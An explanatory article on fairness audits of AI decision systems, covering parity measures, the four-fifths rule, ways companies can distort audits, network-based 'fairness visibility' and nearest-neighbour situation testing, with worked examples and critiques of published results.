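# Fairness measures that depend on what is compared: manipulability results and audits of AI decision systems

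## What does a fairness audit measure, and who chooses what it looks at?

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats groups of people unequally. A decision system is a rule or model that decides whether each person gets a favourable outcome, such as an interview or a loan. In the simplest kind of audit, an auditor sorts people by a characteristic such as sex or race and compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic on which the law or some other rule restricts unequal treatment.

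The result of a fairness audit depends on which people, groups and cases are compared, and the company under audit often makes that choice. Choosing what to compare is harder than the arithmetic, which takes a few lines. A system can treat groups unequally overall and still look fair in the comparisons that an auditor or an affected person happens to see.

### Rates, gaps and ratios

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for an interview, and the system accepts 40 from group A and 30 from group B. Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, is the condition that every protected group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

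Pr(accepted | group A) = Pr(accepted | group B)

Here the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.30, so the condition fails. The difference between the two rates, 0.10, is the parity gap. Auditors seldom require a gap of exactly zero. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a system passes if the size of the gap is no greater than a chosen tolerance. The example fails with a tolerance of 0.05 and just passes with 0.10.

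The impact ratio is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, here 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. It equals 1 when the rates match. The gap and the ratio can rank two systems differently. A system that accepts 4% of one group and 3% of another also has a ratio of 0.75, but its gap is only 0.01, while a system with rates of 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.89. A system that rejects nearly everyone can therefore easily stay within a limit on the gap and still fail to meet a minimum ratio.

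The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines. Under these guidelines, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The example's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold, but two more acceptances in group B would raise it to 0.80.

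It is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In the example, if both groups really had the same chance of acceptance, a standard test puts the probability of a gap this wide at about 14%. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same observed rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that auditors who draw cases one after another until they have enough evidence need many cases when the true disparity is close to the tolerance, and may run out of budget before reaching a verdict.

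Under the guidelines, if the whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not ask the employer to examine its parts. For example, if groups A and B have the same number of applicants, and 60 from A and 40 from B pass a test, the test has an impact ratio of 0.67. If interviews then leave 30 from each group, the whole process has a ratio of 1.

The rule's standing in American federal law is now uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The opinion still allows claims over unequal outcomes, but according to the Justice Department, people who bring one must show that a specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less of it.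 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding the agency's interpretive portions of the guidelines. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, still advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. The 0.8 threshold is also used as a statistical convention outside American employment law. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, adopt it in a study that starts from the European Union's AI Act.

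### Why equal rates do not settle the question

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome. In hiring, acceptance rates must match across groups among applicants who would do the job well, and again among those who would not. Individual fairness, which goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), compares individuals instead of groups. Any two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than the two people differ in what matters for the task.

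A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose 40 applicants in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well, and the system picks exactly those 70. Equalised odds hold, but the parity gap is 0.10. Now suppose 40 in each group would do well, and the system accepts 30 from each, all of them suitable in group A and none in group B. Demographic parity holds, but the system rejects every suitable applicant in group B.

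Hardt and colleagues used a case of this second kind to argue that demographic parity "doesn't ensure fairness". They added that such a case can arise without ill will, when a developer has little training data on one group. Dwork and colleagues described a malicious version, in which an organisation picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. They also relayed an account of firms whose auditors made sure that enough minority candidates were interviewed, while the firms took less care to invite the strongest ones. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the point with a small hiring table in which a third of the men and a third of the women get the job, but some pairs of similar applicants are treated differently.

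Changing the measure does not remove the problem. Individual fairness needs an agreed scale of similarity between people, and Dwork and colleagues counted justifying one among the most challenging parts of their framework. Equalised odds needs a record of true outcomes, which often does not exist for rejected applicants. Hardt and colleagues also proved that no test using only decisions, true outcomes and group membership can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge differently. Two situations can match on all those statistics while the underlying features produce the outcomes in different ways, so that people might call one fair and the other unfair. Whether a system is just therefore depends partly on arguments about what the job requires and what the data record. Demographic parity does have a practical advantage in an audit, because an auditor can compute it from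 two columns of data, the decisions and the groups.

### Who sees what

The company has the most information. It holds the model and the records of past decisions, and in many audits it also learns which cases the auditor wants to examine.

What the auditor sees depends on the arrangement. In the one Lafargue and colleagues describe, the company hands over part of its dataset and the auditor computes the impact ratio on that part alone. In the one Godinot and colleagues describe, the auditor cannot see the model, its code or its training data, but can send it cases and collect the answers. Either way, the audit set is the set of cases on which the auditor computes the measure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the audited company pays a separate organisation to do the audit.

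A regulator can oversee both the company and the auditor. Lafargue and colleagues assume that the regulator has access to the full dataset, so it can recompute the measure and check whether the company's sample was representative. That assumption is optimistic, since Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or never provided it.

An affected person usually knows only their own outcome for certain, and perhaps those of some friends or colleagues. They may also be able to read a published summary, like those New York City's audit law requires for certain hiring tools, but they cannot inspect the records behind it.

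More access to the model would not necessarily produce a better fairness figure. Goyal (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of each resource an auditor had and found that data and computing power matter more for traditional fairness audits, while access to the model matters more for detecting manipulation and lies. So an outsider with plenty of cases can measure a parity gap well if the cases and the answers are genuine, but has trouble checking whether they are.

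### Four choices that can change the verdict

Audits of an unchanged decision system can reach different verdicts depending on whose outcomes are compared, which subgroups are reported, which cases are disclosed, and what answers the auditor receives.

**Whose outcomes to compare.** Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian (2020), in *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective*, studied 2,212 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a large machine-learning conference. The conference accepted 39.3% of the papers with a famous author and 29.9% of the others. The impact ratio was therefore 0.76, almost the same as in the interview example. But the papers without famous authors scored higher on fairness visibility, the share of a group whose outcomes are at least as good as the average among comparable neighbours in a network. Both measures used the same acceptance decisions, but the impact ratio compared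 papers across the whole conference, while fairness visibility compared only papers with co-author ties.

The result of a fairness audit depends on which subgroups it reports. Parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out. A system might accept 35 of 100 applicants in group A and 35 of 100 in group B, but in group B accept 30 of the 50 younger applicants and only 5 of the 50 older ones. A report with one line per group would show an impact ratio of 1. Sometimes the company chooses which groups to report, and sometimes a rule specifies them. The EEOC guidelines, for instance, call for records by sex and by a fixed list of races and ethnic groups, but not by age.

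A company can hide a disparity by choosing which cases to disclose, even if every record it discloses is true. In the earlier example of 200 interview applicants, the system accepted 40 from group A and 30 from group B. Suppose the company gives the auditor records for only 100 applicants, with 20 accepted and 30 rejected from each group. The auditor finds an acceptance rate of 40% in both groups and an impact ratio of 1. Detecting the selection requires the full records and a representativeness test, which is a statistical test of whether the disclosed cases could be a random draw from all cases. Disclosing a sample is not suspicious in itself. The EEOC guidelines let employers with many applicants keep records for only a sample, provided it is appropriate for the applicant population and large enough.

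**Which answers to give.** Even if the auditor chooses a perfectly representative set of cases, the audit can give a wrong result because the company misreports its system's decisions. If the auditor submitted all 200 applicants and the company reported two rejected members of group B as accepted, the ratio would reach 0.80. Ten such false reports would close the gap entirely.

### Deception and accident

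A company can make some of these choices deliberately to present an unfair system as fair through selected data, answers or explanations, which researchers call fairwashing. The same distortions can arise unintentionally. An analyst may export the records that are easiest to reach, or copy the subgroup headings from last year's form. People compare themselves with those they know, a group that no company selected. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may distort an audit inadvertently. They mention shared datasets whose errors undermined published research, and a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

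The evidence for deliberate manipulation of fairness audits consists mostly of proofs and simulations. Lafargue and colleagues played the part of a dishonest company, using standard research datasets. Godinot and colleagues proved how many answers a provider must falsify to pass an audit and tested their countermeasure in experiments. Such work shows that deception is possible and sometimes easy, but it doesn't estimate how often companies do it. Both papers take their examples of real conduct from outside fairness auditing. One cites Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. The other cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. These cases make it reasonable to take the threat seriously, but neither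 involved a measure of fairness between groups.

Unintended distortion has appeared in at least one set of real decisions. The ICLR committees made their choices, and the authors formed their collaborations, before anybody calculated fairness visibility, yet the narrower comparison still reversed the order of the groups. However, Masrour and colleagues computed each paper's "perception" from the network without asking its authors what they thought, so the study shows how the measure behaves on real data but doesn't show what anybody believed.

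An auditor cannot tell from an impact ratio of 1 whether the company engineered it or reached it by chance. To establish intent, an investigator needs other material, such as the full records or an account of how the company drew its sample. In the arrangement that Lafargue and colleagues describe, the company is liable both for an unfair model and for a sample that does not let the auditor evaluate the system's fairness. Under that arrangement, a regulator has reason to test the sample before anyone has shown intent.

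## How can a biased rule look fair to people who compare themselves with those around them?

People who know how only a few friends or colleagues fared may judge a decision by comparing those outcomes with their own. In Masrour and colleagues' mathematical model of such comparisons, a system can accept one group more often than another and still look equally fair to both, or even look fairer to the group it accepts less often.

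### How the model works

The model is a network in which a link joins two people who know each other. Each person has a protected group, a decision (1 if favourable, 0 if not) and a true outcome (1 if they merit the favourable decision, 0 if not). In hiring, the true outcome might be whether the applicant would do the job well. A person's neighbours are all the people within δ links, where δ is the neighbourhood size. With δ = 1, the neighbours are direct acquaintances, and δ = 2 adds acquaintances of acquaintances.

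The idea comes from equity theory in social psychology, which holds that people judge what they receive against what they think they should receive. Masrour and colleagues give the example of a college that admits three of seven similarly qualified students. A rejected student whose friends all got in expects admission more strongly than one whose friends did worse, so the two may see the same decision differently.

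The model gives each person a fairness perception of 1 or 0, and four conditions, or axioms, restrict how this value may behave:

- Locality: it depends only on the person's own decision and the decisions of their neighbours.
- Monotonicity: if a person's own decision improves and their neighbours' decisions stay the same, it cannot fall.
- Neighbourhood expectation: if more neighbours receive the favourable decision and the person's own decision stays the same, it cannot rise.
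- Homogeneity: two people whose surroundings match exactly, in links, characteristics, true outcomes and decisions, have the same value.

These conditions are weak, since a measure that gave everybody a 1 would satisfy all of them. The definition itself does more of the work. A person's expected decision is the share of favourable decisions among comparable neighbours, meaning neighbours with the same true outcome. Then:

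fairness perception = 1 if the expected decision ≤ the person's own decision, and 0 otherwise

Suitable applicants are therefore compared only with suitable neighbours, and unsuitable applicants only with unsuitable ones. The formula divides by the number of comparable neighbours, so it gives no value for a person who has none. The calculations below set the expected decision to 0 in that case, which makes the perception 1.

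The fairness visibility of a group is the share of its members whose fairness perception is 1. Two groups have visibility parity if their shares are equal. Masrour and colleagues interpret a larger difference between the shares as a sign that the groups perceive more bias.

### Why some rejections raise a group's score

When decisions are yes or no, the definition reduces to something simpler. An accepted person has a decision of 1, and no average of ones and zeros can exceed 1, so their perception is always 1. A rejected person has a decision of 0, so their perception is 1 only if the average among comparable neighbours is exactly 0. That happens when they see no accepted comparable neighbour. Call this a rejection without contrast. It follows that:

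fairness visibility = acceptance rate + share of the group with a rejection without contrast

Suppose, as in the earlier interview example, that a system accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and that these rejections make up 5% of group A and 15% of group B.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Rejected, with no accepted comparable neighbour | 5 | 15 |
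| Rejected, with at least one accepted comparable neighbour | 55 | 55 |
| Fairness visibility | 45% | 45% |

Visibility parity holds, although the parity gap is 0.10, because the extra rejections without contrast in group B exactly offset its lower acceptance rate. If there were 20 such rejections, group B would score higher than group A.

The offset can be much larger. In a hypothetical group B, 100 equally suitable applicants are split into ten separate circles of ten, and everyone knows everyone else in their circle. If the system accepts three people in each circle, all 70 rejected applicants know someone equally suitable who got in, and the group's visibility is 30%. If it accepts everyone in three circles and nobody in the other seven, no rejected applicant knows an accepted one, and visibility is 100%. The network and the acceptance rate are the same in both cases.

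Masrour and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where a system rejects everybody, every person's perception is 1. One reason they give for the measure is that discrimination against a qualified member of an underrepresented group also harms other members who observe it. But their formula leaves out this harm, because it counts only the grievance of a person who did worse than comparable people in view. A qualified applicant's fairness perception is 1 if a company rejects her and all of the qualified people she knows, and it is still 1 if the company accepts her and rejects all of them.

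### Papers at a machine-learning conference

The study of ICLR 2020 applied the measure to real decisions. The conference received 2,594 papers. Authors withdrew 382, and the conference accepted 687 of the remaining 2,212. Masrour and colleagues used reviewers' ratings in place of a true outcome, counting a paper as acceptable if its average rating was above 5. They defined famous authors as the 500 machine-learning researchers with the highest h-index (a citation-based measure) on Google Scholar. There were 272 papers with at least one famous author. They linked two papers if the papers shared an author or if their authors had worked together before.

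Papers without a famous author had higher fairness visibility, even though they were accepted less often (29.9% against 39.3%). At δ = 1, most of them had a fairness perception of 1, while most papers with a famous author had a perception of 0.

The rejected papers account for the reversal. More than 40% of rejected papers without a famous author had an expected decision close to 0, compared with around 10% of those with one. Rejected papers made up about 70% of all papers without a famous author and 61% of all papers with one, so these near-zero cases were at least 28% of the first group and about 6% of the second. If all of them had been exactly 0, visibility would have been roughly 58% for the first group and 45% for the second. The actual scores must be somewhat lower, because a rejected paper has a perception of 0 if its expected decision is even slightly above 0.

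Masrour and colleagues suggest that famous authors' papers had fewer expected decisions near zero because they had more links, and that more neighbours produce a higher expected value. But the expected decision is an average, so more neighbours do not in themselves raise it, though they do make an average of exactly 0 less likely. Most rejected papers had low ratings, and the conference accepted about 6.5% of low-rated papers. If each comparable neighbour independently has that chance of acceptance, the chance that none is accepted is 71% for a rejected paper with five such neighbours and 13% for one with 30. A group can therefore score well simply because its members have few people to compare themselves with.

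It is less clear how much of the difference in acceptance rates was bias. Papers with famous authors also had better reviews, with 39.0% counted as acceptable against 30.9% of the others. If the conference had accepted acceptable and unacceptable papers at its overall rate for each, regardless of who wrote them, the two groups would still have had acceptance rates of about 36.5% and 30.3%, so the difference in reviews accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Among acceptable papers alone, the conference accepted 88.7% of those with a famous author and 82.5% of the rest. Masrour and colleagues call this difference significant, but by a standard test, chance would produce one at least as large about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger when they group papers by institution. The conference accepted 90.1% of acceptable papers with an author from a top-ten university and 80.6% of the others,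 a difference that chance would produce about 0.2% of the time.

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020), a separate analysis of the same conference, also found a modest effect of reputation. It predicted acceptance from a paper's average review score, its last author's citations per paper and whether it came from a top-ten institution. Having a last author of about average reputation was worth 0.16 points of review score, and having one at the very top was worth 0.29 points. Controlling for review scores may hide some bias, because reviewers may have known who wrote a paper. Tran and colleagues found that more than half of the 2020 papers were online under their authors' names before review.

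The restriction to papers with co-author ties is an assumption about whom people compare themselves with, and it cannot be tested with this dataset. ICLR publishes its decisions, so authors could look up the outcome for any paper.

### Could a company exploit this?

Masrour and colleagues warn that someone could exploit fairness visibility to mislead people into thinking decisions are fair. Their case study demonstrates the weakness, although nobody chose the links to exploit it. The paper contains no theorem about a manipulator. Such a theorem would have to specify what the manipulator wants, what it can change and what it loses by making those changes.

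In the example of the ten circles, the company manipulates the result only by choosing which 30 members of group B to accept, without altering anyone's friendships or concealing any decisions. To do this, it would need to know who knows whom. A social media platform or an employer might know this about its own users or staff, but a bank probably would not. The company would also have to be willing to choose people by their social circle, which could mean turning down stronger candidates.

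In *Inequity Aversion Pricing over Social Networks*, Amanatidis, Markakis and Sornat (2016) analyse a seller who wants to maximise revenue but must not charge neighbours in a network very different prices. Like a company that wants to avoid complaints, the seller cares about price differences only where customers can see them. Finding the best prices is computationally hard in general, but Amanatidis and colleagues give methods that come close in some natural cases.

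Hiding information can also make a division of goods look fairer. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. In *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) let people hide some of their goods from the others. In practice, hiding a few goods was enough to remove envy. Finding the smallest number that works is computationally hard, but existing algorithms came close to it in experiments on synthetic and real preference data.

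A third line of work concerns the majority illusion, in which most people in a network are of one type but each person's neighbours are mostly of another. *On the Complexity of Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Grandi, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2022) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether types can be assigned in a given network so as to create the illusion, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) notes that if the illusion covered everybody and people adopted the majority opinion among their neighbours, everyone would hold the minority opinion after a single step.

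Hardness results like these offer little protection against a company that wants to manipulate fairness visibility, because they concern the worst case and often the best possible solution. To reach visibility parity, the company only has to make sure that enough rejected people in one group see no contrast with those around them to offset a known gap. In a network of separate circles, it could arrange this by hand.

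### Does a wider view solve the problem?

Masrour and colleagues propose increasing δ as a remedy, so that each person compares themselves with more people. Each increase adds neighbours and removes none, so a rejected person who already sees an accepted comparable neighbour will still see one. The number of rejections without contrast can therefore only fall or stay the same. Masrour and colleagues computed visibility for δ from 1 to 5 and found that it fell in both groups as δ increased, faster for papers without famous authors. At larger values, papers with famous authors had the higher visibility, in line with their higher acceptance rate. When papers were grouped by institution, Masrour and colleagues considered δ = 2 already enough for a good assessment of the bias.

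Their Theorem 2 gives the general result. It assumes that the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins every pair of people, and that the system accepts at least some people who merit it and some who do not. Under these conditions, a group's fairness visibility converges to its acceptance rate as δ grows. The proof has two steps:

1. In a connected network, everybody's neighbourhood eventually includes the whole population. This happens once δ reaches the number of links between the two people who are furthest apart.
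2. Every rejected person then has an accepted comparable neighbour, whatever their own true outcome. No rejections without contrast remain, and only the acceptance rate is left.

In a connected network, demographic parity holds if and only if visibility parity holds for every δ above some value (Corollary 2.1).

The result depends on both assumptions. The ICLR network was not connected, so visibility did not converge exactly to the two groups' acceptance rates. Rejected papers in a separate part of the network with no accepted comparable paper keep a perception of 1 however large δ becomes. The same would happen in a community with no ties to the people a system favours, so the remedy is weakest where groups are most segregated.

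The other assumption fails for a perfectly accurate system. The earlier system accepts exactly the suitable applicants, 40 of 100 in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, so the parity gap is 0.10. Every rejected applicant is unsuitable, and the model compares them only with other unsuitable applicants, who were also rejected. Visibility is therefore 100% in both groups at every δ. The corollary omits the theorem's condition on accepted people but needs it, because visibility parity holds here without demographic parity.

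Now suppose that the system also accepts one unsuitable applicant from group A. In a connected network with δ large enough, all the other unsuitable applicants see that person, and visibility falls from 100% in both groups to 41% in group A and 30% in group B. A single mistake among 200 decisions changes the result from complete fairness to a clear disparity. This happens because, at large δ, the measure counts one undeserved acceptance anywhere as a grievance for every undeserving person the system rejected, whereas at small δ it compares roughly similar people.

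A more basic problem with a wider view is that it no longer matches what a person can see. With δ at its maximum, fairness visibility equals the acceptance rate, so it measures demographic parity accurately, but an auditor could compute that rate without the network. Few people know the outcomes of their friends' friends, let alone of everyone within five links, and the model also requires them to know which of those people deserved to succeed.

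The steady fall in visibility also depends on the decisions being yes-or-no. Suppose instead that the outcome is a salary, and that a person earning $50,000 knows one comparable colleague, who earns $60,000. The person earns less than the average they can see, so their perception is 0. If a wider view adds a colleague who earns $30,000, the average falls to $45,000 and the perception becomes 1.

Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016), in *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, found the same contrast in a model where people divide a resource and compare shares with their neighbours. If nobody envies any neighbour, removing links cannot create envy. But if each person only needs a share worth at least the average of their neighbours' shares, removing links can leave someone below that average. Abebe and colleagues proved that for any two different connected networks on the same people, some preferences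 and some division of the resource meet the average condition on one network and fail it on the other. This holds even if one network links everybody to everybody.

Whoever picks δ can therefore influence the verdict. The ICLR organisers could truthfully have used δ = 1 to report that the decisions looked fairer from the position of papers without famous authors, and a critic could have used a larger δ to report the opposite just as truthfully. The choice would matter less if an auditor had to fix δ before seeing any decisions, or had to publish the results for every value.

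### When a fair rule looks biased

The same arithmetic can also make a fair rule look biased. Suppose a system accepts 35% of each group, all applicants are equally suitable, and acquaintances' outcomes are independent. Each member of group A knows three other applicants, and each member of group B knows ten. A rejected member of group A has a 27% chance of knowing nobody who was accepted, compared with about 1% for a rejected member of group B. Visibility is therefore about 53% in group A and 36% in group B. The system satisfies demographic parity exactly but looks much worse to the better-connected group.

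Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, argues that homophily, people's tendency to form links within their own group, has a similar effect. Unlike in Masrour and colleagues' model, people compare themselves with all of their neighbours, whatever their true outcomes, and the decision may be a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or a no. Two people have a link with probability p(1 + ρ) if they are in the same group and p(1 − ρ) if they are in different groups, where ρ measures homophily. At ρ = 0 group has no effect on who forms links, and at ρ = 1 the groups have no contact. With groups of equal size and ρ = 0.5, about three-quarters of a person's neighbours come from their own group.

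Charpentier's main theorem states that, even under demographic parity, the difference between the groups' visibility at δ = 1 generally grows in proportion to ρ. A short calculation casts doubt on this. If both groups have an average acceptance rate of 35%, the average rate among neighbours is 35% whatever their mix: 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 35% = 35%. Charpentier concedes the point in a remark after the theorem. Under parity the linear term vanishes, and any remaining difference must come from smaller terms, differences in how chances are spread within each group, or differences in the number of links.

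A second remark restores a linear effect when people with more links are also more likely to be accepted. Well-connected people appear in many neighbourhoods, so many others see their higher acceptance rate. This mechanism is plausible, but Charpentier's formula for it cannot be right in general. The formula multiplies ρ by the covariance between acceptance and number of links, and by a coefficient that is always positive. Swapping the names of the two groups reverses the sign of the difference in visibility but leaves ρ and the covariance unchanged. The coefficient must therefore change sign when the group sizes are swapped, and it must be zero when the groups are of equal size.

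The paper's account of well-connected people also contains an error about averages. Its Proposition 4.2 equates two quantities: the acceptance rate among each person's neighbours, averaged over all people, and the average acceptance rate when each person is weighted by their number of links. These can differ, for example in a network of five people where one central person is linked to the other four, who have no links to each other, and the system accepts only the central person. Each of the four outer people sees an acceptance rate of 1, and the central person sees a rate of 0, so the plain average is 4/5 = 0.8. The link-weighted average is 0.5, because the central person has four of the eight link ends.

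*Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (Higham, Hrobat and Tudisco, 2025) sets out the correct conditions, which come from earlier work. If all observations of neighbours are pooled, accepted people are over-represented in the pool exactly when acceptance correlates positively with the number of links. If each person first averages over their own neighbours, as in Charpentier's model, accepted people are over-represented in the average person's view exactly when acceptance correlates positively with a different quantity, calculated for each person by dividing 1 by each neighbour's number of links and adding up the results. This sum is large for someone whose neighbours know few other people, because that person then makes up much of what each neighbour sees.

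The two conditions can even lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one person links two popular people, each of whom has three other acquaintances, and the system accepts only the person in the middle. That person has two links, slightly more than the average of 1.8 among these nine people. The link-weighted average acceptance rate is 12.5%, above the true rate of 11.1%. But only the two popular people see the accepted person, who is one of four neighbours for each of them, so the acceptance rate people see around them averages just 5.6%.

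Charpentier also claimed that visibility converges to the group's acceptance rate as people see more of the network. This is true for yes-or-no decisions under conditions like those of Theorem 2, but not for probabilities. Suppose that in group A, 90% of people have a 38% chance of acceptance and the rest have an 8% chance, while in group B, 10% have an 80% chance and the rest have a 30% chance. Both groups have an average chance of 35%. People who can see everyone compare their own chance with 35%, so 90% of group A and 10% of group B have a fairness perception of 1. Demographic parity holds, but the rule looks extremely biased when people can see the whole network. Charpentier has since limited the convergence claim to realised decisions, and the identity in Proposition 4.2 to the weighted average.

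### What homophily does to a biased rule

Charpentier supports his theorem with a simulation of 400 people, in which the perceived gap rises with homophily while the true gap reportedly stays close to zero. But the simulation builds in a gap between the groups. Seventy per cent of each person's outcome comes from a random draw with a mean of 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B, which alone makes the groups' average outcomes differ by about 0.23, regardless of the network. The simulation therefore cannot show that homophily makes a fair rule look biased.

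Judging by simple arithmetic, homophily hides the bias of a rule that favours one group. Suppose again that the groups are of equal size and that the average chance of acceptance is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Without homophily, everyone's neighbours average 35%, so members of group A are on average 5 points better off than their neighbours and members of group B are 5 points worse off, a contrast of 10 points between the groups. With ρ = 0.5, group A's neighbours average 37.5% and group B's average 32.5%, so each group differs from its neighbours by only 2.5 points and the contrast halves to 5. In general, the contrast is the parity gap multiplied by 1 − ρ. The proof of Charpentier's theorem contains the same factor for groups of equal size, which is hard to reconcile with the rise he reports in the simulation.

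With yes-or-no decisions, homophily (the tendency to know people from one's own group) can reverse the groups' ranking by visibility, even when everyone has the same number of links. Visibility here is the share of people who know no equally suitable applicant who was treated better. Suppose the system accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B, all applicants are equally suitable, and everyone knows three other applicants whose outcomes are independent. If people form links without regard to group, visibility is 56% in group A and 49% in group B, so group B's disadvantage is apparent. If people know only members of their own group, visibility is 53% in group A and 54% in group B.

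## How far does the verdict depend on who is compared with whom?

In the network model, people compare themselves with those they know. An auditor or a court has to choose a comparison group, for example by similarity, by place, or by asking who could have had the job. Switching from one defensible group to another can reverse the finding.

### Comparing each applicant with similar applicants

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions, and auditors often check this with nearest neighbours. For each person, the auditor finds the k people with the most similar records, according to some measure of distance, and looks at their decisions. The consistency score is the share of these neighbours who got the same decision as the person:

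consistency score = 1 − average difference between the person's decision and the neighbours' decisions

Here a favourable decision counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. A system's score is the average over everybody. The calculation does not use protected group membership, so a system that rejects every member of one group can still score well if those members' records mostly resemble each other.

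Situation testing does take protected groups into account. In its legal form, investigators compare how an employer or landlord treats people who are matched except for a characteristic such as sex. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) turns this into a search through past decisions. If a woman complains, the auditor finds the k women and the k men most similar to her and subtracts the men's rejection rate from the women's. A positive difference is a sign of possible discrimination.

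Suppose a company turns Ana down for a job and she complains of sex discrimination. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their test scores plus the difference in their years of experience. The auditor must decide whether a year of experience counts as much as 1 test point or 10.

| Applicant | Test score | Years | Decision | Distance from Ana (year = 1 point) | Distance from Ana (year = 10 points) |
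|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (woman) | 70 | 5 | Rejected | – | – |
| Beth (woman) | 68 | 5 | Rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Cara (woman) | 76 | 5 | Accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Dan (man) | 71 | 8 | Accepted | 4 | 31 |
| Ed (man) | 65 | 5 | Rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Finn (man) | 63 | 5 | Rejected | 7 | 7 |

These six people support several verdicts:

| Setting | Women's rejection rate | Men's rejection rate | Difference | Ana's consistency score |
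|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, year = 1 point | 100% | 0% | +100 points | 1 |
| k = 2, year = 1 point | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| k = 1, year = 10 points | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| k = 2, year = 10 points | 50% | 100% | −50 points | 1 |

Ana has a case only in the first setting, where her consistency score is perfect. Her case disappears if either k or the weight of experience changes. All six decisions fit a rule that ignores sex and accepts anyone whose score plus twice their years of experience is at least 85. In the first setting, then, the difference comes from Dan's three extra years of experience. The comparison does not show whether giving experience that much weight is fair to women.

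In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) found a similar sensitivity in a synthetic dataset of 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank accepts anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. It never uses sex, but women in the dataset have lower salaries and balances. Situation testing flags 55 women at k = 15, 107 at k = 100 and 204 at k = 250. These counts include any positive difference, even one extra rejection among 250. If only statistically significant differences count, the number still rises, from 44 to 148. This is probably because the dataset has fewer women than men, so the 250 women nearest to a complainant include many who are considerably poorer than she is.

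Choosing different men for the comparison has an even larger effect. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a causal model of how sex affects salary and savings to estimate what each woman's finances would have been if she were a man, then match her to men with similar finances to that estimate. A woman earning $35,000 is matched to men earning about $50,800. This version flags 288 women at k = 15 and 534 at k = 250. For the women whom only this version flags at k = 15, 99% of the comparison men chosen by the ordinary method were also rejected, so that method found no contrast. Of the new comparison men, 5% were rejected.

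Demographic parity gives a different result for the same decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri put the probability of acceptance at 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but these figures add up to the overall acceptance rate of 53.5%, so they must be shares of all applicants. The rates within each group are about 39% for women and 61% for men. An auditor could therefore truthfully report a 21-point gap in acceptance rates, or signs of discrimination against either 3% or 31% of women.

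The disagreement is about what a fair comparison should hold constant. A bank can argue that it has to judge applicants on the money they have. The opposing argument is that if discrimination has lowered women's salaries, comparing them with men on the same salary accepts that disadvantage as the baseline. A causal model makes the adjustment for that disadvantage explicit, but Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no such model is uniquely correct and treat it as a view that the people involved agree on. They expect legal requirements or a statistical calculation to determine k, and mention that 30 is common in situation testing outside computing. If a court sets k in advance, the company cannot choose the most flattering value, although the result still depends on the court's choice.

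### How much error can a nearest-neighbour audit absorb?

Neighbours can also change by accident, because of a typing error or a different way of filling in missing values. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, calculates how much error such an audit can tolerate. The decisions, k and the distance measure stay fixed, while each person's record may move by at most a distance ε. The key quantity is the separation margin:

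γ = distance to the nearest non-neighbour − distance to the farthest neighbour

The guarantee takes three steps:

1. The records at both ends of a distance can move by ε, so the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε.
2. The farthest neighbour can therefore move away by 2ε while the nearest non-neighbour comes closer by 2ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε.
3. If γ > 4ε, every neighbour remains closer than every non-neighbour. The neighbours stay the same, and so does the score.

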